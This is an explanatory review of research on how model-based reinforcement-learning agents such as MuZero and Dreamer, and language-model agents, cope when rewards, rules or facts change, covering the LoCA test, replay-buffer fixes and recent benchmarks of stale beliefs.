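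To choose an action, MuZero uses *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of imagined futures through repeated simulations. Each simulation starts at the current state and follows actions that have looked good so far, or that the policy recommends and the search has rarely tried. When it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, it adds the position and gets a value for it from the prediction function. It then credits the actions along its path with

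r₁ + γr₂ + … + γˡ⁻¹rₗ + γˡv,

where the r's are the predicted rewards on the way, l is the number of steps, and v is the value at the end. MuZero favours the action that its simulations tried most often.

MuZero plans a few steps ahead and relies on a cached value, v, for everything beyond that. Each simulation adds one position, so a search with 50 simulations reaches at most 50 steps ahead, and usually far fewer because it tries several actions. If the reward is beyond the steps searched, the choice of action depends on v.

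The replay buffer stores each observation, action and reward, along with the policy and the value that the search produced at the time. To train its value function, MuZero moves the value of a stored state toward

u₁ + γu₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹uₙ + γⁿν,

where the u's are the next n rewards it actually received and ν is the stored search value from n steps later. In the Atari games, n is 10.

Stored search values can undo the benefit of replay. If the agent in the two-door example had stored room A's old value of 10 with its record of going Left, every replay would have given 0.9 × 10 = 9 and kept the stale value.

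### A car that can stop in the valley

Van Seijen and colleagues tested MuZero on a version of Mountain Car, a standard task in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. They called the top of the hill T1 and added T2 at the bottom of the valley, where the car had to come almost to a stop. Close to the top, every action pushed the car toward T1, so it couldn't turn back. The experiment had three phases, which lasted 200,000, 5,000 and 40,000 steps.

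They varied how many steps ahead they trained the model, and how much random noise they added to the policy's recommendations at the start of each search. The noise makes the search consider actions that the policy would neglect. These are MuZero's LoCA regrets, again in thousands:

| Noise | Model trained 3 steps ahead | Model trained 5 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.93 | 6.12 |
| 0.2 | 2.24 | 2.46 |
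| 0.4 | 4.35 | 4.66 |

MuZero's lowest regret was less than a third of Sarsa's 7.30, though the comparison slightly favors MuZero because it uses the best of six settings. With noise of 0.6 or more, MuZero no longer learned the correct policy.

A perfect planner would have scored zero. MuZero's search was probably too shallow to achieve this. It used 50 simulations, while a trip to either end takes roughly 80 to 120 steps, so its choices in the tests must have depended heavily on cached values. Doubling the number of simulations made no substantial difference, but even 100 simulations would rarely reach an end state once the search branches.

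The researchers also tried PlaNet, another program that plans with a learned model, but it never solved the task, so they could not score it.

These results date from 2020 and come from an independent open-source version of MuZero with small networks and a hidden state of only eight numbers. They show that an agent can search with a learned model and still act on stale values, but not how a larger or more recent system would perform.

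### From a score to a verdict

Van Seijen and colleagues concluded that MuZero did substantially better than Sarsa but was still "a fair amount away from ideal model-based behavior". Later papers describe this result more harshly. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) says that MuZero could not adapt effectively "even on simple tasks". *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) says that it "actually lacks this core capability".

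The tone changes because Wan and colleagues interpret the score differently, arguing that it is weak evidence about planning beyond whether it is above zero. The agent is scored in the third phase, when it can travel everywhere again and even a model-free learner will adapt. Good exploration or a good representation of the task can speed up this adaptation without any planning. MuZero's lead over Sarsa may therefore have little to do with its model.

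The regret also depends on where the tests start and how long the agent has to reach T2. If chance affects the agent's moves, even the best policy will sometimes end at T1, so a perfect planner may not have zero regret.

Their version of the test compares the agent's average reward in each phase with the best possible average, using starting points from all over the task, instead of measuring regret. An agent is adaptive if it comes close to the best average in both the first and second phases. If it does so only in the first phase, it is not adaptive, and if it fails in the first phase, the test is inconclusive. The third phase is used only to rule out simpler problems, such as a learning rate that has become too small for the agent to learn anything new.

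Wan and colleagues applied this test to three similar learners on the grid, where a quarter of moves now went in a random direction. Each learner updated one value per step.

| Model | Value it updates | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| One step | A random state's | Adapted |
| One step | The current state's | Did not adapt |
| Two steps | A random state's | Did not adapt |

All three did about equally well in the first phase, so their speed on a single task gave no hint of the difference.

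The learner that updates only the current state has what Wan and colleagues call Failure Mode 1. While stuck near T1, it corrects only the values there. Suppose the entrance to the one-way area is three steps from T1. The entrance's value falls to 0.94, but the two cells before it keep their stale values of 3.65 and 3.54. From the nearer cell, entering now looks worse than turning back, and from the farther cell, the nearer one still looks best. The agent therefore goes back and forth between them and earns nothing. Sarsa earned more in this phase because it kept going to T1 and collecting a reward of 1.

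The learner with the two-step model depends on the old policy (Failure Mode 2). It updates values across the whole grid, but outside the area near T1, its model's predictions are still based on the agent heading for T1.

The same design can score very differently on the two versions of the test. A learner that updates only the current state had a regret of 1.72 in the original test, which is close to perfect. With a correct model, it needs few visits to correct a value once it can travel again. It fails the newer test because it has not corrected those values in advance.

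Both versions test one narrow ability. The experimenter makes sure the agent sees the new reward, so an agent that would never find the change by itself can still pass. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues stress that LoCA is a tool for analysis, not a benchmark of general performance. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) points out that the rewards in the test are fixed amounts and the transitions never change, and proposes harder versions with random rewards and changing transitions.

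### Why did MuZero fail?

Wan and colleagues did not run MuZero again, but they attribute its result partly to a variant of Failure Mode 1. During the second phase, MuZero keeps replaying old trips from the rest of the task. The search values stored with those trips were computed when the reward at T1 was 4, so the training targets for those trips stay the same however much the agent learns about the new reward.

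This explanation may not hold, because Van Seijen and colleagues report that their MuZero had a *target network*, a recent copy of the network that helps to stabilise training, "similar to MuZero Reanalyze". In that variant, the target network supplies a fresh value in place of the stored ν. If their program did the same, stored values can't have been the main cause. Old rewards in the buffer may also have contributed (the next section covers two more failure modes involving the buffer), or the second phase may have been too short for the new reward to spread.

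Van Seijen and colleagues suspected that parts of MuZero depended too much on the old policy. A later study, *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023), supports this, although it did not change any rewards. The researchers trained dozens of MuZero agents on three tasks: balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout. They compared the rewards each model predicted for short sequences of actions with the true rewards. The errors were larger for sequences the agent was less likely to take.

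MuZero's dynamics function predicts the result of one action at a time, so it isn't tied to a policy the way a two-step model is. But it learns from what the agent does, and an agent that has settled on T1 rarely travels to T2, so the function's predictions for that trip are likely to be among its worst.

He and colleagues also had the agents search without the policy's recommendations, using imagined random play instead of the cached values. This search failed completely with the learned model in the landing task and Breakout. The policy normally keeps the search to familiar actions, where the model is more accurate. After a change, the policy would steer the search away from the unfamiliar actions it needs.

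### Recomputing old targets

An agent can also refresh its stored targets with *Reanalyse*, which DeepMind introduced with MuZero in 2019. Reanalyse reruns the search on old observations from the buffer, using the latest network. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains, this updates the policy and value targets but leaves the raw experience unchanged.

Reanalyse was meant to help MuZero learn more from less data. With 200 million frames of each Atari game, MuZero with Reanalyse reached a median score of 731% of the human level, while the best model-free program in the comparison reached 431%. Schrittwieser, Hubert and colleagues (2021), in *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model*, later used Reanalyse to learn entirely from stored games.

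In the LoCA test, Reanalyse might remove Failure Mode 1. After the agent learned that T1 gives a smaller reward, new searches would lower the values of stored states near T1, and further searches could then correct the values of states further away.

But Reanalyse does not change the rewards in the buffer. Suppose n is 5 and an old record starts five steps before T1. The target for its first state is 0.97⁴ × 4 = 3.54, although the correct value is now 0.89. A new search does not change this target, because the episode ends before the point where the target would use the new value. Schrittwieser and colleagues acknowledge that the value targets still depend on the old actions, and found that using the observed rewards helped more than it hurt, but the rewards in their games never changed. With little data, even unchanged rewards can cause trouble. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*,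 which in 2021 introduced EfficientZero, a version of MuZero that needs less data, attributes some of MuZero's difficulties to these multi-step targets.

Nobody seems to have published a LoCA result for an agent that fully recomputes its old targets, so it is unclear how much this would help.

### A correct map with stale values

A more recent experiment shows that stale values can mislead a search even when its model is perfect. In *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, Tamassia and Böhmer (2025) used MuZero's predecessor, AlphaZero, which searches with the true rules instead of a learned model. They trained its network on 8-by-8 mazes with two walls that each had one gap, then froze the network, moved the gaps, and gave the search the new layout.

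When both gaps had switched sides, the standard search did badly, even with a larger planning budget. The frozen network still gave high values to the cells in front of the old gap, so the simulations kept running into the wall there. Each failed attempt lowered the estimate only through discounting, much as Dyna-Q's values fell slowly after its path closed.

Tamassia and Böhmer changed the search in three ways. It always followed the highest estimate, kept the useful part of its tree from one move to the next, and no longer allowed a simulation to return to a cell it had already visited. With these changes, the agent solved the reversed mazes on a small search budget, although its network had learned nothing new. The ban on returning mattered most. Without it, the agent's score fell close to zero, and even a tree of 512 positions did not get past the wall.

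The mazes were small and deterministic, and the agent always knew its exact location, which makes it easy to recognise a cell it has already visited. MuZero would also have to learn the new layout before searching it.

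## PlaNet and Dreamer: old data against forgetting

MuZero may have failed the LoCA test partly because its replay buffer held old search values. PlaNet and Dreamer, two programs by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, avoid this problem because they store only the agent's observations, actions and rewards. But neither program adapted when Wan and colleagues gave them a similar test.

### Planning and practising in a learned model

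Both programs learn a *world model*, a neural network that reduces each camera image to a list of numbers and predicts how those numbers and the reward will change after an action. They train it on short sequences drawn at random from the replay buffer.

PlaNet plans with its model before every move. It draws many random sequences of actions, predicts the total reward of each, and keeps the best ones. It then draws new sequences similar to those, repeats this for several rounds, and carries out the first action of the resulting plan. In the LoCA test, it compared 4,000 sequences of 50 actions in each of 25 rounds. PlaNet stores no values, so its choices go out of date only if its model does.

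Dreamer acts on a stored policy and uses its model only for training. *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation* (Kauvar, Doyle and colleagues, 2023) describes a three-step cycle in which the agent acts and saves its experience, trains the model on saved experience, and then trains its policy and values on imagined trajectories that start from remembered states. Like a Dyna agent, Dreamer can have a correct model and still act on a policy it has not yet retrained with that model.

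### A robot arm with two targets

In the new task, *ReacherLoCA*, the agent sees a simulated arm from above and turns its two joints to move the tip. Two targets, T1 and T2, are in opposite corners. At first, each step with the tip on T1 earns a reward of 4, and each step on T2 earns 2. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the tip needs only about 25 actions to reach a target.

The reward at T1 then drops to 1, and the agent trains only inside the one-way area around T1. From anywhere outside that area, it should now go to T2, which earns nearly 2,000 per episode, compared with nearly 1,000 at T1.

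Wan and colleagues tested two versions of each program, one of which kept every transition in its buffer. The other emptied the buffer at the start of each phase and refilled it with 50 episodes of random movement. This second version had outside help, since an agent would normally have to discover the change itself. Both versions of both programs failed to adapt.

### T1 overrated, or T2 forgotten

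To find out why, Wan and colleagues mapped the reward that DreamerV2's model predicted at each position of the tip. When the agent had kept its old data, the model still predicted too high a reward at T1. They call this interference from old data Failure Mode 3. In a later experiment, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues reported a prediction of about 2.5, high enough to make T1 look better than T2.

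If the model averages the conflicting records of T1, and a share p of them are old, it predicts 4p + (1 − p) = 1 + 3p. This falls below 2 only when p is less than one third, so the new records must outnumber the old ones by more than two to one. In the later experiment, DreamerV2 trained for 1 million steps before the change and 1.5 million after it. If it spent most of that time at T1, about 40% of the T1 records were old, and the average was about 2.2.

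DreamerV2 with its old data also did badly in the third phase, when it could move freely again. It kept going to T1, even after much longer training. Every visit added a correct record, so the average should eventually have fallen below 2. Something besides averaging may therefore have kept the agent there.

After the agent emptied its buffer, the map was correct at T1 and completely wrong everywhere else. All its new data came from around T1, and training on that data destroyed what the network had learned about the rest of the space. This is *catastrophic forgetting*, or Failure Mode 4.

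Shared weights can explain the forgetting. Suppose T2's features overlap with T1's so that training at T1 changes T2's prediction half as much as T1's. When training lowers T1's prediction from 4 to 1, T2's falls from 2 to 0.5. T1 again looks better, although T2 has not changed. Replaying a few records of T2 would bring its prediction back to 2, but the agent has deleted them.

Changing the size of the buffer can't solve both problems, because a large buffer keeps the stale records of T1 along with the useful records of T2, and a small one soon loses both.

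### Why linear Dyna escaped

If T1 and T2 shared no features, training at T1 could not affect the prediction at T2. Wan and colleagues used this idea in *adaptive linear Dyna*, which they tested on the Mountain Car task.

The agent covers the car's positions and speeds with several overlapping grids. Each cell is a feature that is on when the car's state falls inside it. With five grids of 14 by 14 cells, only 5 of 980 features are on at a time, so a state shares features only with its close neighbours. The agent can therefore update its model from each step as it happens, without replaying old rewards.

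The agent still needs to update the values of distant states, so it keeps a separate buffer of states it has visited and plans from those. The buffer holds no rewards, so a change at T1 can't make it wrong. The buffer must be large, or states near T1 soon fill it and the agent stops updating the others.

A 2012 version of linear Dyna failed the same test. It planned from artificial states with only one feature on, which matched no real position of the car. After Wan and colleagues replaced these with remembered states, the agent came close to the best possible result, even when half of its actions had random effects.

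They then built a version that used neural networks for the model and the values. It needed a buffer of real transitions to train the model, so it faced the same dilemma as Dreamer. They tried different buffer sizes and also drew half the training data from rewarded steps, but the agent adapted poorly even with the best setting. With longer training, the model completely forgot the reward at T2.

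Grids are practical for Mountain Car because two numbers describe its state. With 14 divisions per number, a state described by six numbers would need about 7.5 million cells per grid, and a camera image has thousands of numbers.

### Deleting only the old records nearby

Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues kept the neural network and changed which records the agent deletes. When an ordinary buffer is full, it deletes its oldest record. Their *local-forgetting* buffer deletes the oldest record near the new one, so new data from T1 replace old data from T1 without deleting the records of T2.

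To do this, the agent needs a measure of which states are near each other. It first moves at random and trains a network that turns each state into a point. For a state s, the next state s′ and a random set of other states u, training minimises

d(s, s′)² + (β − Σ d(s, u)²)²,

where d is the distance between two points. The first term pulls successive states together. The second spreads the other states out until their squared distances add up to β. The agent then freezes this network and handles each new transition as follows:

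1. It finds all stored transitions that start within a set distance of the new one.
2. If their number has reached a set limit, it deletes the oldest.
3. It adds the new transition.

In a grid world with 256 states and a limit of 100 records per state, the buffer held about 25,600 transitions. A neural Dyna agent with this buffer adapted, while agents with ordinary buffers of up to 1.8 million transitions did not. Agents with the two largest ordinary buffers behaved nearly optimally for a while, when new records of T1 already outnumbered the old ones and enough data from elsewhere remained. Their performance then fell as data from around T1 came to far outnumber the rest.

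PlaNet and Dreamer train on sequences, so deleting single steps would leave gaps. Instead, the agent keeps the whole sequence but blanks out the old reward, so the model can still learn from the movements, which have not changed. With this buffer, DreamerV2's model predicted a reward of about 1 at T1 and kept its prediction for T2, and both programs came close to the best possible result. DreamerV2 also succeeded when the targets moved to new positions in every episode.

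The method depends on the measure of nearness, and the agent can't learn good distances in parts of the space that random movement doesn't reach. A new wall or doorway could also change which states are near each other, while the frozen network would still give the old distances. If the neighbourhood is too large, the agent deletes correct records beyond the changed area, and if it is too small, stale records survive. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues add that their targets were only a short distance away, and that Dreamer's planning might need changes for longer trips.

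### A separate reward predictor for each region

The agents in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* divide the space into regions and can correct their predictions for one region without retraining those for the others. After exploring at random, each agent groups states by their rewards. In these tasks it always found three groups: T1, T2 and everywhere else. It keeps a separate list of records for each group and uses it to train a reward predictor for that group. The predictors share the rest of the network.

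The agent also trains a classifier to flag unfamiliar rewards. When T1 first pays 1, the following happens:

1. The classifier flags the reward, and the agent identifies the region it came from.
2. The agent clears that region's list.
3. It freezes the rest of the model and retrains only that region's reward predictor on new data.
4. It updates its values with predictions for all three regions, using the same number of samples from each.

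Equal sampling keeps the large amount of T1 data from dominating the updates. In every task, agents with partial models adapted much faster than those with local forgetting. The partial-model agents needed about as much memory and time as ordinary agents. A simpler design with three complete models also worked, but took three times as much of both.

This method assumes that the changed area matches one of the regions. If a reward changed in one corner of "everywhere else", the agent would delete its records for most of the space. The classifier might also miss a change, such as a drop at T1 from 4 to 0, because its training examples of unfamiliar rewards are amounts the agent has never seen, and 0 is the usual reward elsewhere.

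The agents also succeeded when rewards varied randomly and the area around T1 became slippery. But the slippery floor is a weak test of adapting to new transitions. The agent should now avoid that area, so it hardly matters if the frozen part of the model mispredicts movement there.

### Replaying what the model predicts badly

Kauvar and colleagues left the contents of the buffer alone and changed how often the agent trains on each record. With their method, *Curious Replay*, the chance of choosing record i is proportional to

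cβᵛ + (|L| + ε)ᵅ.

Here v is how many times the agent has replayed the record, L is the model's error on it, and ε is a small constant. With their settings of c = 10,000 and β = 0.7, the first term falls from 10,000 to about 282 after ten replays and 8 after twenty. The model therefore trains often on new records at first, and later only those it still predicts badly keep a high priority.

In three simulated control tasks, Kauvar and colleagues restricted how the body could move for 500,000 steps, then removed the restriction. After another 250,000 steps, DreamerV2 averaged a return of 508 with Curious Replay and 121 without it. In Crafter, a survival game in which each new tool makes further tasks possible, Curious Replay raised DreamerV3's score from 14.5 to 19.4.

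The researchers also let a version of Dreamer that seeks out uncertainty explore an empty arena, and then added a ball. With ordinary replay, the agent took ten times as long to touch the ball as it did when the ball had been there from the start. Curious Replay made it more than six times faster. When the researchers later removed the ball, the model's predictions for scenes with a ball did not get worse, while those of an agent that emptied its buffer at that point got much worse.

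The method assumes that a large error means the model has not yet learned something. In the LoCA test, a large error could also come from an outdated record. Once the model predicts a reward of 1 at T1, replaying an old record with a reward of 4 produces a large error, and the formula makes the agent replay that record more often. Kauvar and colleagues say they did not design the method for rewards that change, as they do in LoCA.

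### When gravity doubles

No LoCA result seems to exist for DreamerV3 or other newer world-model agents. *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025) includes local changes, but it measures only changes in DreamerV3's prediction errors, not whether the agent adapts. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) reports that DreamerV3 took about 40,000 steps to adapt from a simulated car to a real one and 10,000 to adapt to a single change in the real car. It leaves reward changes to future work.

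Recent tests have mostly changed how the agent's whole body moves. Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, trained DreamerV3 to make a simulated figure walk, then doubled gravity or halved the strength of the figure's motors. One agent continued training on all its data. Another reset the part of its model that predicts movement. The third kept its network but cut its buffer from about 150,000 transitions to the latest 10,000. The table gives average returns over three runs.

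| Change | Frames since the change | Kept all data | Restarted the model | Dropped old data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity doubled | First 30,000 | 268 | 171 | 323 |
| Gravity doubled | Next 60,000 | 256 | 441 | 459 |
| Motor strength halved | First 30,000 | 172 | 183 | 278 |
| Motor strength halved | Next 60,000 | 173 | 440 | 467 |

Dropping old data and restarting the model worked about equally well in the end, but agents recovered faster when they dropped data. In these comparisons, the agents responded at the moment of the change. Yang also had the agent detect doubled gravity itself, using a CUSUM test on its model's prediction error. The test detected the change after 200 to 1,000 frames, with no false alarms beforehand, and the agent recovered just as well.

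When gravity increased by only 50%, dropping old data hurt performance. The agent that kept all its data recovered to its pre-change level of about 900, while the one that dropped its old data levelled off at about 716.

Stronger gravity affects every step the agent takes, so the agent can replace its old data just by continuing to walk. In the LoCA test, only the old rewards recorded at T1 are wrong, and the agent can't collect new data anywhere else. If it kept only its latest 10,000 transitions, it would soon lose every record of T2 and forget the reward there.

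### Is it worth dropping the old data?

Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026), in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, analyse when dropping data helps. Suppose a model has to estimate one number, such as how strongly a motor responds, by averaging N records with random noise of standard deviation σ. A share ρ of the records are stale, and the old value differs from the new one by M. If the agent uses only the latest w records, of which a share ρ_w are stale, its expected squared error falls by

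(ρ² − ρ_w²)M² − σ²(1/w − 1/N).

The first term is the benefit of having fewer stale records, and the second is the harm from having fewer records overall. Dropping data therefore helps only if the change is large enough. If conditions keep switching back and forth, recent records may be stale as often as older ones. The first term is then zero, so dropping data only adds noise.

Their experiments with DreamerV3 and a walking figure followed this pattern. Each figure is an average return over five runs.

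| Change | Kept all data | Kept latest 10,000 transitions |
|---|---|---|
| All motors at half strength | 177 | 323 |
| One motor disabled | 232 | 404 |
| Motor strength alternates | 481 | 290 |
| No change | 936 | 735 |

Keeping the buffer small after the change may also explain much of the harm under mildly increased gravity. In the last row, where nothing changed, limiting the buffer to 10,000 transitions lowered the return to 735, close to the 716 in the gravity experiment. In separate runs with motors at half strength, an agent that emptied its buffer once and then let it grow again reached 425, compared with 288 for a permanently small buffer and 220 for keeping everything.

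The benefit also varied with the learning method. For TD-MPC2, another agent with a world model, dropping data made almost no difference after a motor was damaged, but it was still harmful when conditions alternated.

Yang and colleagues also tried a program that chooses whether to drop old data based on how strongly the joints respond to the agent's actions. It worked from complete records of past runs, so it could not yet guide an agent during learning. It detected the halved motor strength in all five runs, one episode after the change, but made the better choice in only three.

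### A correct model with a lost skill

Dreamer's stored policy can fail even if the buffer keeps the model accurate. Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, trained DreamerV3 on four small grid tasks in turn and kept all the data. By the end, its scores on the second task had fallen to 0.35, 0.51 and 0.25 in three runs, below the passing score of 0.6. But its model could still distinguish rewarded from unrewarded steps in that task as well as it could just after learning the task.

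Nijjer then froze the model and retrained only the policy on imagined experience. Dreamer's usual training method did not reliably restore the skill in any of the three runs. In another version, the agent imagined many attempts, used the model to score them, and trained its policy to copy the best quarter. This restored the skill in all three runs without any new steps in the real task.

The old tasks and their rewards had not changed, so these policies had deteriorated rather than become stale. In the LoCA test, DreamerV2's usual training was enough to correct its policy once local forgetting had corrected its model. Nijjer's results suggest that such training may not always be enough, at least when an agent has to retain several skills.

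## Language models and agents when facts or rules change

A *language model* is a neural network that predicts text, and a language-model agent is a program that uses such a model to choose actions and feeds the results back to it. Developers usually freeze the model's weights before release, so the agent resembles the frozen learner described at the start, except that it can read. Its *context*, the text it receives as input when it responds, can include new information that its weights lack.

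A language model agent can rely on several kinds of outdated information. It may have learned a fact in training that is no longer true. Many agents also have a memory store, and a search program copies notes from it into the context when they seem relevant, even though the situation they describe may have changed. The agent may also have based its plan on an assumption from earlier in the same task that no longer holds.

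None of these has to be a cached value in the strict sense. A note that a user cycles to work doesn't estimate any reward, and the agent still has to reason from it to an action, so it is more like an entry in a one-step model. These cases resemble stale cached values in that the agent stored something that was once right and now uses it without checking. They differ once the agent receives news of the change. A cached value is a single number that new experience updates, whereas an old note and its correction can both be in the context, and the model has to choose between them.

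An agent may act on old information because it doesn't check for changes, doesn't notice what new evidence implies, or notices but still doesn't act on it. These failures need different remedies, and some experiments can distinguish between them.

### Facts a model can recite but not use

Models can have trouble using what they know even when nothing has changed. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) tested in *Latent learning* whether models can learn latently, as rats did when they explored mazes without food. The researchers trained small models from scratch, so they knew exactly what each one had seen.

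In one test, the models learned 4,096 codebooks, each replacing 40 symbols with others. Some training texts listed a codebook's pairs, some used it to encode a message, and some did both. For certain codebooks, the researchers kept some of the listed pairs out of every encoded message in training. The models could recite these pairs, and they could use them when the list was in the context. Without the list, they scored close to zero on messages that used only these pairs.

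Another test used 20,000 statements of the form "X contains Y" and the reverse of all but 200 of them. The models could reverse a statement given in the prompt, but again scored close to zero on the 200 missing reversals.

The third test took place in simulated mazes with 20 objects each. The agents trained to reach 15 of the objects and often passed the other five, which differed from maze to maze. Some agents learned by reinforcement from images, and others learned to copy the best routes on text maps. Both kinds were much worse at finding the other five objects. They still found some, since an agent can come across an object by exploring. An agent with a one-step model could have planned a route to anything it had passed, so these agents seem to have stored something more like a separate habit for each goal.

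Lampinen and colleagues then gave the models the relevant training episode to read, usually along with some irrelevant ones. The models did very well on the held-out codes and reversals. In the mazes, the episodes helped significantly, but the agents still did far worse than on trained objects, perhaps because they had to work out a long series of moves instead of recalling one fact.

Neither larger training batches nor irrelevant episodes produced the same benefit. Even with the right episode, models scored only about 12% on the held-out reversals and 6% on the codes when the researchers removed the training texts that showed a fact and its use together.

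The researchers chose the episodes themselves, but a real agent would have to find the right one. If the maze had changed since that episode, the episode would be stale too. A developer could instead have the model work out further uses of its knowledge during training, much as a Dyna agent rehearses, but they would have to guess which uses will matter.

### Rules that change without warning

In *AdaExploreBench*, Wang, Lai and colleagues (2026) changed the rules of a task partway through without telling the agent. Each of their 256 episodes gives the agent a job in finance, healthcare, cybersecurity or manufacturing. As a production planner, for example, it sees orders described by eight numbers and picks one of four responses, from leaving the schedule alone to moving the order to another line. A hidden rule sets the payoff of each response based on three of those numbers.

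The agent handles 12 batches of eight cases and sees its payoffs after each batch. Before a batch, it can test up to 16 cases of its own design and see the payoff for every response. After the fifth, sixth or seventh batch, one of the three numbers stops mattering, a different one takes its place, and the effect of another reverses. Just before the change and at the end, the researchers ask the agent which numbers matter and in which direction.

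Agents gave the same assessment before and after the change in 36.3% of the episodes where they answered both times. In the table, a score of 0 means random choices and 100 means the best possible ones. The last column shows how well the agent's two assessments captured the actual change, also out of 100.

| Model | Score | Old tests repeated after the change | Same assessment twice | Change identified |
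|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3 | 10.3 | 12.1% | 63.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9 | 7.0 | 21.9% | 47.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.9 | 16.0 | 29.4% | 44.5 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 37.7 | 5.5 | 54.2% | 25.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1 | 0.7 | 65.6% | 10.0 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 20.6 | 0.1 | 44.3% | 10.3 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 12.3 | 1.0 | 29.6% | 13.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1 | 0.2 | 33.3% | 6.3 |

Llama revised its assessment in two thirds of episodes but was nearly always wrong about what had changed, so a revised assessment doesn't show that the agent understood the change. An unchanged assessment is also ambiguous, because the agent may not have looked, or may have looked without drawing a conclusion.

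GPT-6 Luna probably often failed to check for a change. It repeated less than one old test per episode, so it rarely saw the same case give a different result. It still should have been able to detect the change from its payoffs. Among the six models that had learned enough for their scores to drop, the score fell by an average of 26.9 points in the first batch after the change. In the last two batches, these models were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level.

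When Wang, Lai and colleagues required seven of the models to run tests before every batch, the average number of different tests rose from 43 to 63 per episode, but scores did not reliably improve. GPT-6 Luna tripled its tests, and its score fell slightly. When the researchers instead left all past cases and their results in the context, scores rose by 10.3 points on average. The researchers suspect that agents choose uninformative tests, though they did not measure this directly. Qwen3.8 27B was the only model that did worse with the past cases in context, possibly because it relied on results from before the change.

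In one episode, GPT-6 Sol failed to notice that a rule had reversed. At first, falling output on a production line called for a stronger response, and after the change, rising output did. The agent tested two cases that differed only in this trend, and the results were consistent with the new rule. It correctly worked out which number had replaced another, but at the end it still reported the old direction for the trend. For an order on a line with falling output, it chose the strongest response and scored −0.33, when a milder one would have scored 0.5.

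Agents missed such reversals more often than replacements. In 17.7% of episodes they got the whole replacement right but missed the reversal, while in 4.1% they got the reversal right but not the whole replacement. Reversals are also harder to get credit for, because the agent must have known the right direction both before and after the change.

### A key that stops working

In *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a program around the language model controls when the agent gathers evidence and when it drops a belief. The model's weights stay frozen, and the program keeps a list of rules that predict what an action will do under certain conditions. When a prediction fails or the agent lacks a fact it needs, the program forms hypotheses and may use some of the agent's moves to run an experiment. A rule can guide actions only after evidence from at least two episodes supports it.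 If later evidence contradicts the rule, the program narrows, suspends or drops it.

The researchers tested this in a world of two rooms, where the agent has 24 steps to open a locked door and lift a box on the other side. A red key matches the door but never works. The blue key works for the first 20 episodes and the green key for the next 20, and the agent isn't told about the switch. Two harder versions also break ordinary expectations. The baseline uses the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, but no learned rules. The table gives success rates before and after the switch.

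| Version | Frozen baseline | EvoBelief |
|---|---|---|
| Only the key switches | 48%, 50% | 83%, 78% |
| Box lifts only if the door is shut and the agent's hands are empty | 0%, 0% | 62%, 95% |
| Key only unlocks the door, which the agent must then open with empty hands | 2%, 0% | 78%, 82% |

The baseline did about as well after the switch as before because it had no rule about the blue key that could go stale. The comparison therefore shows the combined benefit of learning rules and revising them, but doesn't isolate the benefit of dropping the old ones.

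In one run, the blue-key rule failed at the start of episodes 21 and 22, and the program dropped the old evidence after the second failure. The agent succeeded again in episode 24, and an experiment in episode 26 confirmed the rule for the green key.

Without experiments, the agent's success rate in the two harder versions of the task fell from 79% to 0.4%. In another comparison, a version of the agent that experimented and learned rules but never acted on them succeeded in 57% of episodes, compared with 70% for the full agent. Experimenting often completed much of the task, since the agent had to open the door to find out which key worked.

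It also helped that the blue key failed on the agent's usual path, like the gap that closed in Sutton's maze. EvoBelief doesn't experiment on questions that a trusted rule already answers, so the agent would probably have missed a quicker way into the room if one had opened while the blue key still worked.

### Old notes beside new ones

An agent with a memory store doesn't have to discover a change that a user mentions. But Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* that a model can have the new fact in its context and still answer with the old one. They gave two small models numbered statements and told them that later statements replace earlier ones. One statement might be that Pierre Beaumarchais wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, and a later one that Thomas Kyd wrote it.

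On 74 questions, both models answered perfectly when they saw the new fact and three unrelated ones. When the old fact replaced one of the unrelated ones, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5 7B and 87.8% for Qwen3 14B. All 50 new errors repeated the old fact. Many of the old facts, including that Beaumarchais wrote the play, were true in the real world, so the models may have relied on what they learned in training as well as on the outdated statement.

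Users often mention a change without saying which earlier information is now out of date. In *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a user who cycles to work might mention months later that they have broken a leg. The researchers wrote 400 such scenarios and asked three questions about each, in separate conversations. For the cyclist, they might ask whether the user still cycles to work, request a maintenance plan for a bike the user supposedly rides every day, and ask for help with this week's commute.

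The table gives the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the language models tested. In some scenarios, the new message concerns the same fact as the old one, as when a user who lived in Seattle sets up utilities in Portland. In others, such as the broken leg scenario, the new message concerns a different fact that affects the old one.

| What the model has to do | Same fact | Related fact |
|---|---|---|
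| Say that the old fact no longer holds | 92% | 69% |
| Reject a request that assumes it still holds | 30% | 14% |
| Take the change into account without a reminder | 71% | 55% |

The model could often identify a change when asked about it directly but did not use it when giving advice. It may have detected the change without applying it, or it may detect a change only when a question refers to the old fact.

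Chao and colleagues also examined LightMem, a program that manages notes for a language model. When a new message arrived, LightMem's search found the old note among the closest matches about 60% of the time, but the program marked only 3.3% of those notes for updating, so old and new notes stayed in the store together. Even when the search found the new evidence, the model accepted an outdated assumption in the user's request 99% of the time.

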